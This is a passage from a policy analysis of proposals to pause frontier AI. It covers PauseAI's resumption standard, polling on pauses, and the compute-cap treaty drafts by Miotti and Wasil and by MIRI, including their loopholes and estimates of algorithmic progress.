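"Guaranteed" is even harder to interpret. The agency would presumably judge whether a guarantee was good enough, since it approves training runs, but PauseAI never gives it a standard of proof. The group's explanations point to different standards. Its article on the risks of a pause would have development resume when "provably safe AI" becomes possible. The same article would end the pause once there is a "good enough consensus" that people know how to build aligned AI (AI that reliably acts on the aims people intend) and have the institutions to do it carefully and democratically. Barten and Meindertsma required regulators to be convinced that a model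 would not risk a takeover or an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. Regulators could be convinced decades before a proof of safety exists, and neither standard is the same as expert consensus.

No developer could offer much of a guarantee today. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI*, AI has no established science or framework for managing risk like those that other safety-critical industries rely on, so PauseAI's conditional rule, read strictly, now bans everything above the triggers. The group accepts that this ban might be permanent, which fits poorly with the word "temporary" in its headline. It writes that if the alignment problem turns out to be unsolvable, "we should never allow training of such systems".

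Critics say that researchers need to study more capable models to learn how to make them safe. PauseAI replies that this is one reason for an approval process, which would let researchers learn from bigger systems if their safety could be assured. A standard that requires proof of safety would weaken this reply, because the agency could not approve a bigger system until researchers had the proof they hoped to get by studying it.

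Loosening the standard would undermine PauseAI's answer to another objection, that a pause would give less careful companies time to catch up with the leaders. PauseAI answers that this would be a fair concern about a fixed-length pause, but that its own pause lasts until developers can prove their systems safe, so careless companies could not simply resume. That answer works only if the agency requires something close to proof.

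The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worried that a pause could turn into a permanent taboo on AI. PauseAI thinks the remedy is to state clearly when development should resume. This is good advice, but PauseAI's own text doesn't quite follow it.

### The slogan and the treaty

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* summarises the proposal as a call to "globally halt frontier AI development" until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. The treaty is narrower than this summary in one respect, since its main rule restricts training, while "development" could also include research, data collection and software built around existing models. It is also broader, because a company could be years behind the leaders and still exceed the 86 per cent threshold. That score was close to the frontier in 2023, but METR lists 91.8 per cent for OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024.

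PauseAI's leaders have a practical reason for simplifying. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes argue that a movement needs one clear demand because it can't rally behind a "carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". They see the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and say they would support a better one if it emerged. They also say that PauseAI typically leaves policy writing to organisations such as MIRI. This may explain why the triggers read more like a sketch for negotiators than a finished rule.

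The simplification carries a risk that PauseAI itself has identified. PauseAI expects any real pause to be a political compromise, and warns that the wrong compromise, such as a national pause that lets a worse actor build human-level AI first, might be worse than no pause. Yet it also writes in its proposal that individual countries "can and should" act right now, especially the United States. A legislator who took the slogan at face value and passed a national halt would be doing something PauseAI recommends on one page and warns against on another.

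### What the polls asked about

PauseAI says the American public strongly supports a pause and cites figures of 64 and 69 per cent. The higher figure matches a YouGov (2023) poll of 20,810 US adults on 3 April 2023. YouGov first told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". In total, 69 per cent chose one of the two supportive answers.

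The same number appears in PauseAI's *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*, which credits the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, with finding 69.1 per cent support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Whichever poll PauseAI had in mind, the question was about a six-month pause, but PauseAI's own pause has no fixed length. The group says it is "NOT like the six-month pause" in the open letter. "Some kinds" of development is also so vague that each respondent could imagine a different halt.

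The 64 per cent figure doesn't match any result in that list of polls. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI development until safety is proven. The survey's condition for ending the pause is much closer to PauseAI's, but the survey dates from October 2025, and PauseAI was already citing 64 per cent a year earlier.

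Support drops when the question is more neutral. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, told respondents only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and added a short account of the opposing view. It estimated that 51 per cent of US adults would support a pause on certain kinds of AI research and 25 per cent would oppose it. In three YouGov versions, support was between 58 and 61 per cent. One of those also included a short statement of opposition and got 60 per cent, so the counterargument alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Rethink Priorities' respondents could also choose a neutral answer, and about a fifth did. PauseAI includes the Rethink Priorities survey in its list of polls, as 50 per cent, but leaves it out of the range in the proposal.

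Public support also depends on the kind of AI. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), which reviews about 28 surveys, concludes that most people support a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI. In the Sentience Institute survey, 62.9 per cent supported a ban on general AI smarter than humans. These results are compatible because someone can want to keep today's AI and still oppose building AI smarter than humans.

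Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67 per cent of 1,509 US adults favoured a pause and 16 per cent opposed it. The survey asked about pausing "developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks" until stronger regulations were in place. This is narrower than the title, which suggests a pause on anything more powerful than current models. A respondent could support the pause in the question and still accept a company training another DeepSeek-V3, which PauseAI would forbid.

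Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, cites autumn 2026 polls from The Wall Street Journal and Politico as evidence that Americans across the political spectrum want a pause on AI development itself. Citing CNBC, he adds that most Americans, including 70 per cent of Democrats, would support American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who campaigns for a halt, doesn't give the wording of any of the questions. As he summarises it, the CNBC result concerns a pause by one country's companies that ends when legislators step in. Krueger himself wants an "immediate, indefinite, and international moratorium", and PauseAI wants a treaty with an agency to enforce it. People who support the pause in the CNBC poll do not necessarily support either of these proposals.

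## Treaty drafts that cap training compute

Three published treaty drafts use training compute as their main measure, while PauseAI uses it as one of three triggers. All three drafts would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of PauseAI's limit. They differ on how to treat smaller runs and existing models, and on who decides.

### The 2023 draft by Miotti and Wasil

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) presents a complete treaty text, which Miotti drafted with Akash Wasil. States would have to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of any civilian or military system above the Moratorium Threshold, which starts at 10^24 FLOP. Anyone who develops or uses a system between that limit and the lower Danger Threshold, which starts at 10^21 FLOP, would have to show that they follow suitable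 safeguards, such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. The draft also bans human-level AI, regardless of how much compute it takes.

This is the harshest of the three drafts because it bans "possession and use" of models above the limit, with no exception for existing ones. OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4, which was already on the market in 2023 and was about twenty times over the limit by Epoch AI's estimate. Representative Casar could not have promised under this treaty that people would keep ChatGPT. Anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model above the limit would have had to delete it. The middle band is wide enough to include GPT-3, so even a business using that model would have had to document its safeguards.

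The draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now mostly train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster. Read literally, the definition would count a run entirely in 16-bit arithmetic as zero FLOP. A more sensible reading converts by length, so that two 16-bit operations or four 8-bit operations make one FLOP. The ban would then allow almost 4 × 10^24 operations in an 8-bit format, more than it took to train DeepSeek-V3. Training Qwen3-8B took 1.7 × 10^24 operations, which would be illegal if each operation counted as one FLOP, but legal after conversion if Alibaba used 16-bit numbers.

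The draft also leaves unclear who could correct the thresholds. The states would meet in Geneva within about a year of the treaty taking effect, and at least once a year after that, to review the Moratorium Threshold. Miotti expects the thresholds to come down, since dangerous systems will need less compute over time. But the draft sets no voting rule for these meetings. It gives the power to adjust both thresholds to an international agency that doesn't exist yet, and the states only promise to negotiate about it in good faith. Once it exists, the agency could also lift the Moratorium Threshold if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

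### MIRI's thresholds and definitions

MIRI has published two treaty texts. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and would create a world agency that every country could join. A November 2025 report by Scher and colleagues reuses most of the draft's wording but puts the United States and China in charge. Scher and colleagues republished the agreement in July 2026 in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference.

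Both MIRI texts forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. They allow new runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under oversight, and require neither a report nor approval for runs below 10^22 FLOP.

| Training run | Miotti | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^21 FLOP | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| 10^21 to 10^22 | Developer must show safeguards | No duty | No duty |
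| 10^22 to 10^24 | Developer must show safeguards | Government reports the run; 30 days' silence means approval | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Above 10^24 | Ban, including possession and use | Ban on training, with possible exceptions | Ban on training, with possible exceptions |
| Post-training above 10^23 | No separate limit | Ban | Ban |

MIRI calls these numbers its best guesses. It expects models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP to be safe with current algorithms, and it wanted a margin in case methods improve. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed that limit by mid-2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the later text says about 30 are above 10^25 FLOP. The book draft cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists. That treaty required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

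MIRI's treaty would not scrap existing models. Developers have published the parameters of many large models, so MIRI thinks it isn't feasible to stop people from using them. MIRI does think governments can prevent large modifications to them, which is why the treaty limits post-training separately.

Both texts define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based methods (the usual ones, which use the backward pass) or by other kinds of search or learning. The definition explicitly includes pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Post-training is any run after a model's pre-training, as well as all further training of a model created before the treaty took effect, even if the developer would call it more pre-training. Unlike PauseAI's proposal, MIRI's rules therefore clearly allow a developer to fine-tune an existing model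 for safety, as long as the run uses no more than 10^23 FLOP and goes through oversight if it uses more than 10^22.

MIRI's counting rule is stricter than Miotti and Wasil's. The developer counts the operations in the format it used, converts them to the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, and takes the higher figure. Suppose a run takes 8 × 10^23 operations. If they are 8-bit, the equivalent is about 4 × 10^23, so the count stays at 8 × 10^23 and the developer gains nothing from using shorter numbers. If they are 32-bit, the equivalent is 1.6 × 10^24 and the run is illegal. These figures assume that the conversion is proportional to the number of bits, as in MIRI's measure of chip speed, because neither text gives a conversion rate.

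### What sixteen chips can do

Both MIRI texts leave small groups of chips outside the inspectors' control, up to the computing speed of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. The book draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At full speed, sixteen of them perform

16 × 9.9 × 10^14 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

A run of 10^22 FLOP then takes about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or two years. Real clusters are slower because chips spend part of the time waiting for data and for one another. At 40 per cent of full speed, the same runs take 18 days and five years. The last column of the table shows a large data centre for comparison.

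| Size of run | 16 H100s at full speed | 16 H100s at 40% | 10,000 H100s at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 7.3 days | 18 days | 42 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | 73 days | 6 months | 7 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 5 years | 2.9 days |

Scher and colleagues also calculate that 10^22 FLOP would take 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP would take two years, but they assume the chips run at half their top speed in an 8-bit format, in which an H100 is about twice as fast as in a 16-bit format. They conclude that people with undeclared chips could reach 10^22 FLOP but would find it somewhat impractical to reach 10^24.

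This is reassuring about new models, but sixteen undeclared chips could still take the post-training of an existing model past the limit of 10^23 FLOP. That would take about ten weeks at full speed, or half a year at 40 per cent of that speed. It would break the treaty, but inspectors don't monitor these chips and would have to learn about it some other way, perhaps from a whistleblower.

A developer with 10,000 H100s could start a training run and reach the prohibited threshold in under three days. Inspectors who learned about the run only after it started would have very little time to stop it, so the steps required before training begins matter a great deal.

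### A run of 10^23 FLOP under each MIRI text

Training a new model with 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10^23 FLOP, a third of what GPT-3 took. That is well within the range that MIRI would allow under oversight.

Under the book draft, the developer's government reports the training run to the new International Superintelligence Agency before the run starts. The report includes the training code and an estimate of the compute, and the agency's staff get supervised access to the data. If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved. The agency can extend this deadline any number of times, but the government can appeal against excessive delay.

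MIRI's notes describe this arrangement as "reporting but not approval", which doesn't fit the article they comment on, since it treats the agency's silence as approval and allows the agency to deny a run. The only ground it gives for a denial is insufficient access to the data, so it is doubtful that the agency could refuse a fully documented run because it expected the model to be dangerous. But the agency can extend its review indefinitely, so it has little need for a power to refuse. It can also pause a run that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". In practice, the developer could start after 30 days unless the agency intervened.

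Scher and colleagues instead prohibit the run from starting until an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present at the facility, approve it in writing. Either inspector can refuse or demand changes, and the text specifies neither a deadline nor grounds for refusal. The inspectors must also check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list, partly because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. The phrase "reporting but not approval" no longer appears in the notes, and MIRI confirms in its summary that both countries' inspectors must approve such runs.

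A start-up in California would therefore need a Chinese official's signature to train a model with a third of GPT-3's compute, a Chinese university would need an American official's, and a company in any other member country would need both. If relations between the two governments soured, either could stop all legal training above 10^22 FLOP by telling its inspectors to sign nothing. That would lower the effective limit to a hundredth of the official one without any change to the treaty. Under the book draft, if the agency did nothing, every run up to 10^24 FLOP could start a month after it was reported.

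The rule is different if the same 10^23 FLOP goes into modifying an old model. The ban applies to post-training runs "exceeding" 10^23 FLOP, so this run would be legal with approval, but any larger one would be illegal. A developer training a new model from scratch could use up to ten times as much compute.

### Exceptions and emergency changes

Both MIRI texts allow exceptions, called carve-outs, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the director-general, the chief official under either text, considers safe. A carve-out can permit supervised runs above 10^24 FLOP, and neither text sets an upper limit on them. It can also create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

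The book draft requires a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council to grant an exception. The council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries, so the elected countries could approve an exception even if all five permanent members opposed it.

Under the US–China draft, a technical body grants the exception, and either government can veto it. The presumption of approval applies only to the technical body. The draft does not specify whether the developer of a medical model would still need the two inspectors' signatures.

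Developers could stretch the "safety evaluations" category furthest. A company might use the argument of PauseAI's critics to ask to train a larger model for safety research. The treaty text doesn't specify whether that counts as a safety evaluation, so the decision would depend on the director-general and the votes.

The director-general can also change the FLOP thresholds immediately if "inaction poses a security risk". If someone published a method that trains equally capable models with a tenth of the compute, the director-general could lower the ban's threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. A run that had already used 5 × 10^23 FLOP would presumably have to stop, because a government that discovers a run above the threshold must halt it.

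An emergency change lasts 30 days. In the book draft, the Executive Council then has 24 hours to reach a consensus. If it fails, a simple majority of those present and voting can keep the new threshold. In the US–China draft, both governments must agree to keep it, so one refusal would restore the old threshold. Neither text restricts the director-general to lowering the thresholds or forbids a second emergency change when the first expires.

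Ordinary revisions are slower. In the US–China draft, the technical body can test new models to see whether the thresholds are still suitable, and can change the thresholds unless either government vetoes the change. MIRI also plans a conference every three years to review the whole agreement, whereas Miotti and Wasil wanted one every year.

### Split runs, unfinished runs and generated data

MIRI's limits apply to each training run, and neither of its texts limits the total compute of all the runs on one model. A company could give an existing open-weight model ten post-training runs of 9.9 × 10^22 FLOP each. Every run would be legal, but together they would use nearly ten times the post-training limit. A company could get a new model past the overall ban in the same way, by pre-training it with just under 10^24 FLOP and then adding some post-training.

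Inspectors would at least know about these runs, since each is above 10^22 FLOP. Under the US–China draft, inspectors could refuse the fourth or fifth run. Runs below 10^22 FLOP are a bigger gap because nobody has to report them. A hundred runs of 9.9 × 10^21 FLOP also add up to 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and a data centre with 10,000 H100s could do them one after another in three days.

Inspectors in the data centre would probably notice if a training run was stopped and restarted, but they would need a rule against it. Both texts forbid "activities that materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), but only "as described" in the treaty, so this ban depends on the same thresholds. Scher and colleagues also restrict research into training methods that are optimised to evade the thresholds, but stopping and restarting a run hardly requires research.

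A limit on the total compute used for each model would close this gap. Miotti and Wasil's wording comes close to this, because their threshold applies to a system and the compute "required to develop" it. But a cumulative limit would eventually stop ordinary maintenance of old models. Updating a model of 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. Its developer could do this about 167 times before reaching 10^23 FLOP, and could not update the model after that, even to fix faults that users discovered later.

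A training run that is half finished when the treaty takes effect is also hard to classify. Suppose a company has put 5 × 10^23 FLOP into pre-training by that date. If the treaty counts the whole computation as one run, the company may add another 5 × 10^23. If it counts only operations after it takes effect, the company may add a full 10^24. If it treats the half-trained model as an AI "created" before the treaty, the rest is post-training, and the company may add only 10^23.

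MIRI's definition of post-training seems to favour the strictest of these results, since a half-trained model already has parameters and can produce text. But neither text specifies when a model counts as created. Both texts also require the company to report the run before it begins, which it can't do.

If the run has already passed 10^24 FLOP, the government must halt it, and it may resume only with the agency's approval. That approval is a second way around the ban, since the book draft requires a two-thirds vote for a carve-out but not for resuming a run. A company that finishes training before the treaty takes effect can keep and use a model of any size, which gives every developer a reason to hurry while governments negotiate. Miotti and Wasil's ban on possession removes that incentive.

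A cap on training compute can also miss the computation used to produce training data. A company might spend 10^25 FLOP having an existing model write and check solutions to mathematical problems, then train a new model on the best ones with 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Writing and checking the solutions is inference and changes no parameters, so under MIRI's definition it isn't part of a training run. The new model would be legal, although more than nine tenths of the compute behind it went into its data.

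For reinforcement learning, the natural reading of MIRI's definition counts the compute used both to generate the model's attempts and to update its parameters. But a company could generate a large batch of attempts, save them, and train on them later as a separate job. By the ten-to-six ratio given earlier, that would reduce the compute counted for a run from 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is over the post-training limit, to 9 × 10^22, which is under it.

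Scher and colleagues partly address this by including data generation among the methods used to create frontier models and allowing supervised runs to use only approved techniques. The technical body could therefore leave a way of generating data off the approved list, and inspectors could then refuse the run. The 10^25 FLOP in the example would still not count towards any threshold. It might count under Miotti and Wasil's wording, if generating the data is part of what was "required to develop" the system.

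### Compute as a stand-in for capability

MIRI would rather limit what models can do than how much compute goes into them. But as it explains in the notes to the book draft, nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training, so it uses compute as a proxy. MIRI also thinks numerical limits prevent arguments about wording. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, so they didn't have to argue about whether a test was "large".

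Compute is a good basis for a ban that has to apply before training, because a model's dangerous capabilities are hard to predict at that point. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's loss, but the loss doesn't show whether a model could plan a cyberattack. The hard cases come mostly from the drafts' wording, and a longer definition could fix several of them.

Once a supervised training run has started, both MIRI texts also let officials test the model's capabilities. The agency or technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if it finds the results "worrisome". Neither text specifies which abilities would justify a pause, so a developer could keep to every numerical limit and still not know whether it would be allowed to finish.

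MIRI chose a cap of 10^24 FLOP based on what models could do with mid-2025 algorithms. It also proposes limits on research to keep those algorithms from improving.

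## How capability can grow under a training cap

A cap in FLOP limits how much computation goes into training a model, but developers get more capability from the same computation every year. OpenAI used roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020 and about the same to train gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from 2025. The newer model scores far higher on MMLU, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, but MIRI's treaty would put both in its supervised range and treat them the same.

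### How fast a cap would have to fall

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year. To keep forbidding the same capabilities, a cap that starts at T₀ has to fall after t years to

T(t) = T₀ / g^t

The same relation gives the time it takes for a capability to become cheaper by a factor R:

t = log R / log g

MIRI's proposal would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and leave runs below 10^22 FLOP unsupervised. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs 10^24 FLOP today will need less than 10^22 after log 100 / log g years. That is about 4.2 years if g is 3 and 2.6 years if g is 6. Anybody with sixteen H100s could then train a model with that capability in one to three weeks without reporting it.

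Capabilities that now take more training compute than the limit allows also come within it as training becomes more efficient. DeepSeek-V3 used 3.3 times MIRI's limit. An equally good model would fit under the limit after 13 months if the compute needed falls threefold each year (g = 3), or after eight months if it falls sixfold (g = 6). Scher and colleagues accept that models trained at the limit will be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time an agreement takes effect.

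They also point out that the smallest group of chips worth monitoring shrinks by the same factor each year. MIRI's allowance of sixteen unmonitored H100s would have to fall below a single H100 after about two and a half years at g = 3, or a year and a half at g = 6. Barnett thinks governments would probably no longer be able to control AI through compute if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

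Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2 on its own, which is nearly two years of progress at g = 3. If somebody published a comparable invention, regulators would have little warning that their cap was out of date.

### Estimates of the yearly factor

The usual figure of 3 for g comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which makes g 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. The 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a g between 5.3 and 1.8. The estimate covers only pre-training, and its data end before reasoning models appeared, which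 work through a problem at length before answering.

A later estimate is twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They then related capability C to training compute F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the capability gained from more compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. Among frontier models, b rises by 0.297 a year, so g is exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6. But the estimate of k uses only twelve models from three Llama families. Llama 2 alone gives a g of 4, Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

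Their scale also allows a rough estimate of how much a freeze on compute would slow progress. Frontier models have improved by about 0.55 units a year, and Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart. At fixed compute, developers would therefore need about three and a half years for another improvement of that size, compared with less than two at the recent pace. Because k is uncertain, the time needed at fixed compute could be anywhere from two to ten years.

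The highest estimates come from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025. Scher takes several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score, he fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The median line gives a g of 16, and an average using his own weights gives about 60. The lines for individual scores range from 2 to about 30,000, so neither figure deserves much trust. Scher's overall guess is 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

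One of his comparisons shows what a high g would mean for a treaty. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model did better with about a tenth of the training compute. MIRI's draft would ban training the older model but allow training the newer one under supervision, because that took only about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. However, the newer model costs more to run because it writes so many more tokens per answer.

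Readers of Scher's post objected that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, which makes progress look faster. Scher also made a prediction that others could check. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had taken about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and he expected someone to match its score with about 1.9 × 10^23 by 29 September 2026. One of his critics predicted 3 × 10^23, with an 80 per cent interval that ended at 10^24. Even the critic therefore expected a model too large for MIRI's cap to have an equal below the cap within a year. (Anyone checking the result needs the 2025 version of the index, because Artificial Analysis changes the tests in it.)

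| Estimate | What it covers | g | Time for 10^24 FLOP to become 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 3 | 4.2 years |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pre-training, frontier models | About 6 | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI newsletter, best guess | All training | About 10 | 2 years |
| Scher, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 | 1.7 years |
| Scher, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | About 60 | 1.1 years |

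The Epoch newsletter, whose author worked on some of these estimates, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and gives an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50 for the best guess in the table.

The right estimate for a treaty depends on the treaty's purpose. Scher measures how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability with less compute, which is the relevant rate for keeping today's best capabilities away from small groups. A treaty against superintelligence concerns capabilities that nobody has reached, and progress there may be slower because there is no stronger model to learn from.

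Even on a single date, developers under the same cap can reach different capabilities. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed for a given capability varies by a factor of up to 61 between developers. At g = 3, that is nearly four years of progress. If the best developer's methods leaked, the others could improve considerably without discovering anything or using more compute.

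### Whether a cap would slow the progress itself

All these estimates come from years when developers were also using much more compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If better methods depend on bigger training runs, a cap would reduce g as well.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of neural network. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at a scale of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times. Most of that gain comes from switching to transformers and from better balancing model size with the amount of training text. Developers may therefore have gained much of their measured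 efficiency by using a few old ideas at ever larger scale.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. In that model, capability eventually stops rising if compute stops growing. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports a literature review and some small tests, which found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. A treaty that forbade large experiments would make such advances harder to find.

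Relying on this would be risky. The transformer comparison used runs of at most 10^18 FLOP, so the figure for 10^23 is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Better data can also improve a model at a fixed scale, and the Epoch newsletter notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Researchers have had little reason to specialise in small runs while they could buy more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that under a lasting limit they might learn to use small runs much better, as university labs already do to some extent.

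### Reinforcement learning, inference and distillation

Developers can also improve a model after pre-training. MIRI's cap and Miotti and Wasil's both count reinforcement learning, while PauseAI's may not.

A count of training operations doesn't measure how much they improve a model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. The Epoch newsletter lists another estimate, that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. A regulator who added reasoning training to pre-training would record an increase of at most 10 per cent for a gain that seems equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute.

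MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training makes sense for this reason. It equals 3 per cent of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, which may or may not be enough to turn a model of that size into a good reasoning model. The compute used for reasoning training grew about tenfold every three to five months in the period Epoch studied. That pace can't last once reasoning training takes up most of a developer's compute, but until then the capability a developer can get from a given total of compute keeps changing.

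Inference is a bigger gap, because a model can do better on a problem by trying it a hundred times and picking its best answer, without any change to its parameters. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing compute thresholds and finds that none of them covers inference. MIRI's definitions also leave it out, and they explicitly exclude prompting from the methods the treaty would control. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples many answers. The second model would be just within MIRI's cap.

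The size of this gain varies a lot. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, notes that many techniques reach a plateau, after which more inference hardly helps. A model at GPT-4's level might gain little from 100,000 times its normal inference compute until researchers found better ways to use it. But Ord also reproduces a chart from the ARC Prize, which tests models on abstract puzzles, and it shows no plateau across a ten-thousandfold increase in inference compute.

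Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The caps count the compute used to train the new model, but MIRI's doesn't count the compute used to train the model that produced the outputs. According to the Epoch newsletter, an early distilled model called DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the capability of BERT, an older language model, with about 3 per cent as much training compute. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) finds that training on another model's worked-out reasoning becomes worth the compute at around 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning a model of that size on a billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1/200 of the level where MIRI's supervision begins.

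However, according to the Epoch newsletter, distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper but doesn't by itself produce a model more capable than the best teacher model. Under a treaty that leaves existing models in use, as MIRI's does, distillation would mainly spread today's frontier capabilities to smaller models. That is a serious problem if those capabilities are already dangerous, but a much smaller one if the treaty only has to prevent superintelligence.

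### The dispute over compute thresholds

In *On the limitations of compute thresholds as a governance strategy* (2024), an early and influential critique, machine learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed compute threshold is a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

In the best-known defence of compute thresholds, *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is the most suitable available measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk, regulators can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* takes a similar view but adds that a threshold should be "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny"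 and should include a way to update it.

This defence is convincing for the laws it was meant for, but it supports a ban less well. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to fill in some forms and run some tests, whereas a ban would stop the model altogether. If a cap lets a dangerous model through, there may be no second stage to catch it, especially below the level at which supervision starts.

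Later evidence has supported both sides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks, and Ho, Denain and colleagues put it 0.56 units higher on their scale, about a year of progress at the frontier. A cap between the two models' training compute would have allowed GPT-5 while banning the weaker GPT-4.5. Epoch's *Three issues* predicts that the problem will get worse as reasoning training takes a larger share of the total.

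*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes a larger role to compute. In the period it covers, frontier training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times more efficient. It concludes that compute was the main source of progress at the frontier, and that efficiency mattered more for reducing the compute needed to reach existing capabilities. That fits the GPT-5 case reasonably well, since a model can easily outperform another of the same generation that used more training compute, even if compute explains most of the difference between generations. A cap far below the frontier would still rule out a great deal, but its drafters couldn't be confident about which individual models it would stop.

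### Lower caps, capability tests and limits on inference

The obvious fix is to lower the cap as methods improve. The treaty drafts allow for this, but someone has to choose a value for g, the factor by which methods improve each year. Suppose the parties lower the cap threefold each year and the true factor is 6. After four years, the cap permits models as capable as those that 16 times the original cap would have allowed with the original methods. If the parties instead lower the cap sixfold each year and the true factor is 3, after four years the cap is a sixteenth of what they intended.

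If a party vetoed a reduction under the US–China draft, the old cap would stay in force and allow more capable models each year. If reductions were automatic, whoever opposed them would have to act to stop them. Even automatic reductions have a limit, because at g = 3 the cap reaches the unsupervised level of 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years.

Capability triggers such as PauseAI's don't require an estimate of g, but someone still has to forecast the model's score. Regulators would also have to specify how much inference the test allows, and account for users who run more inference than that or fine-tune the model after the test.

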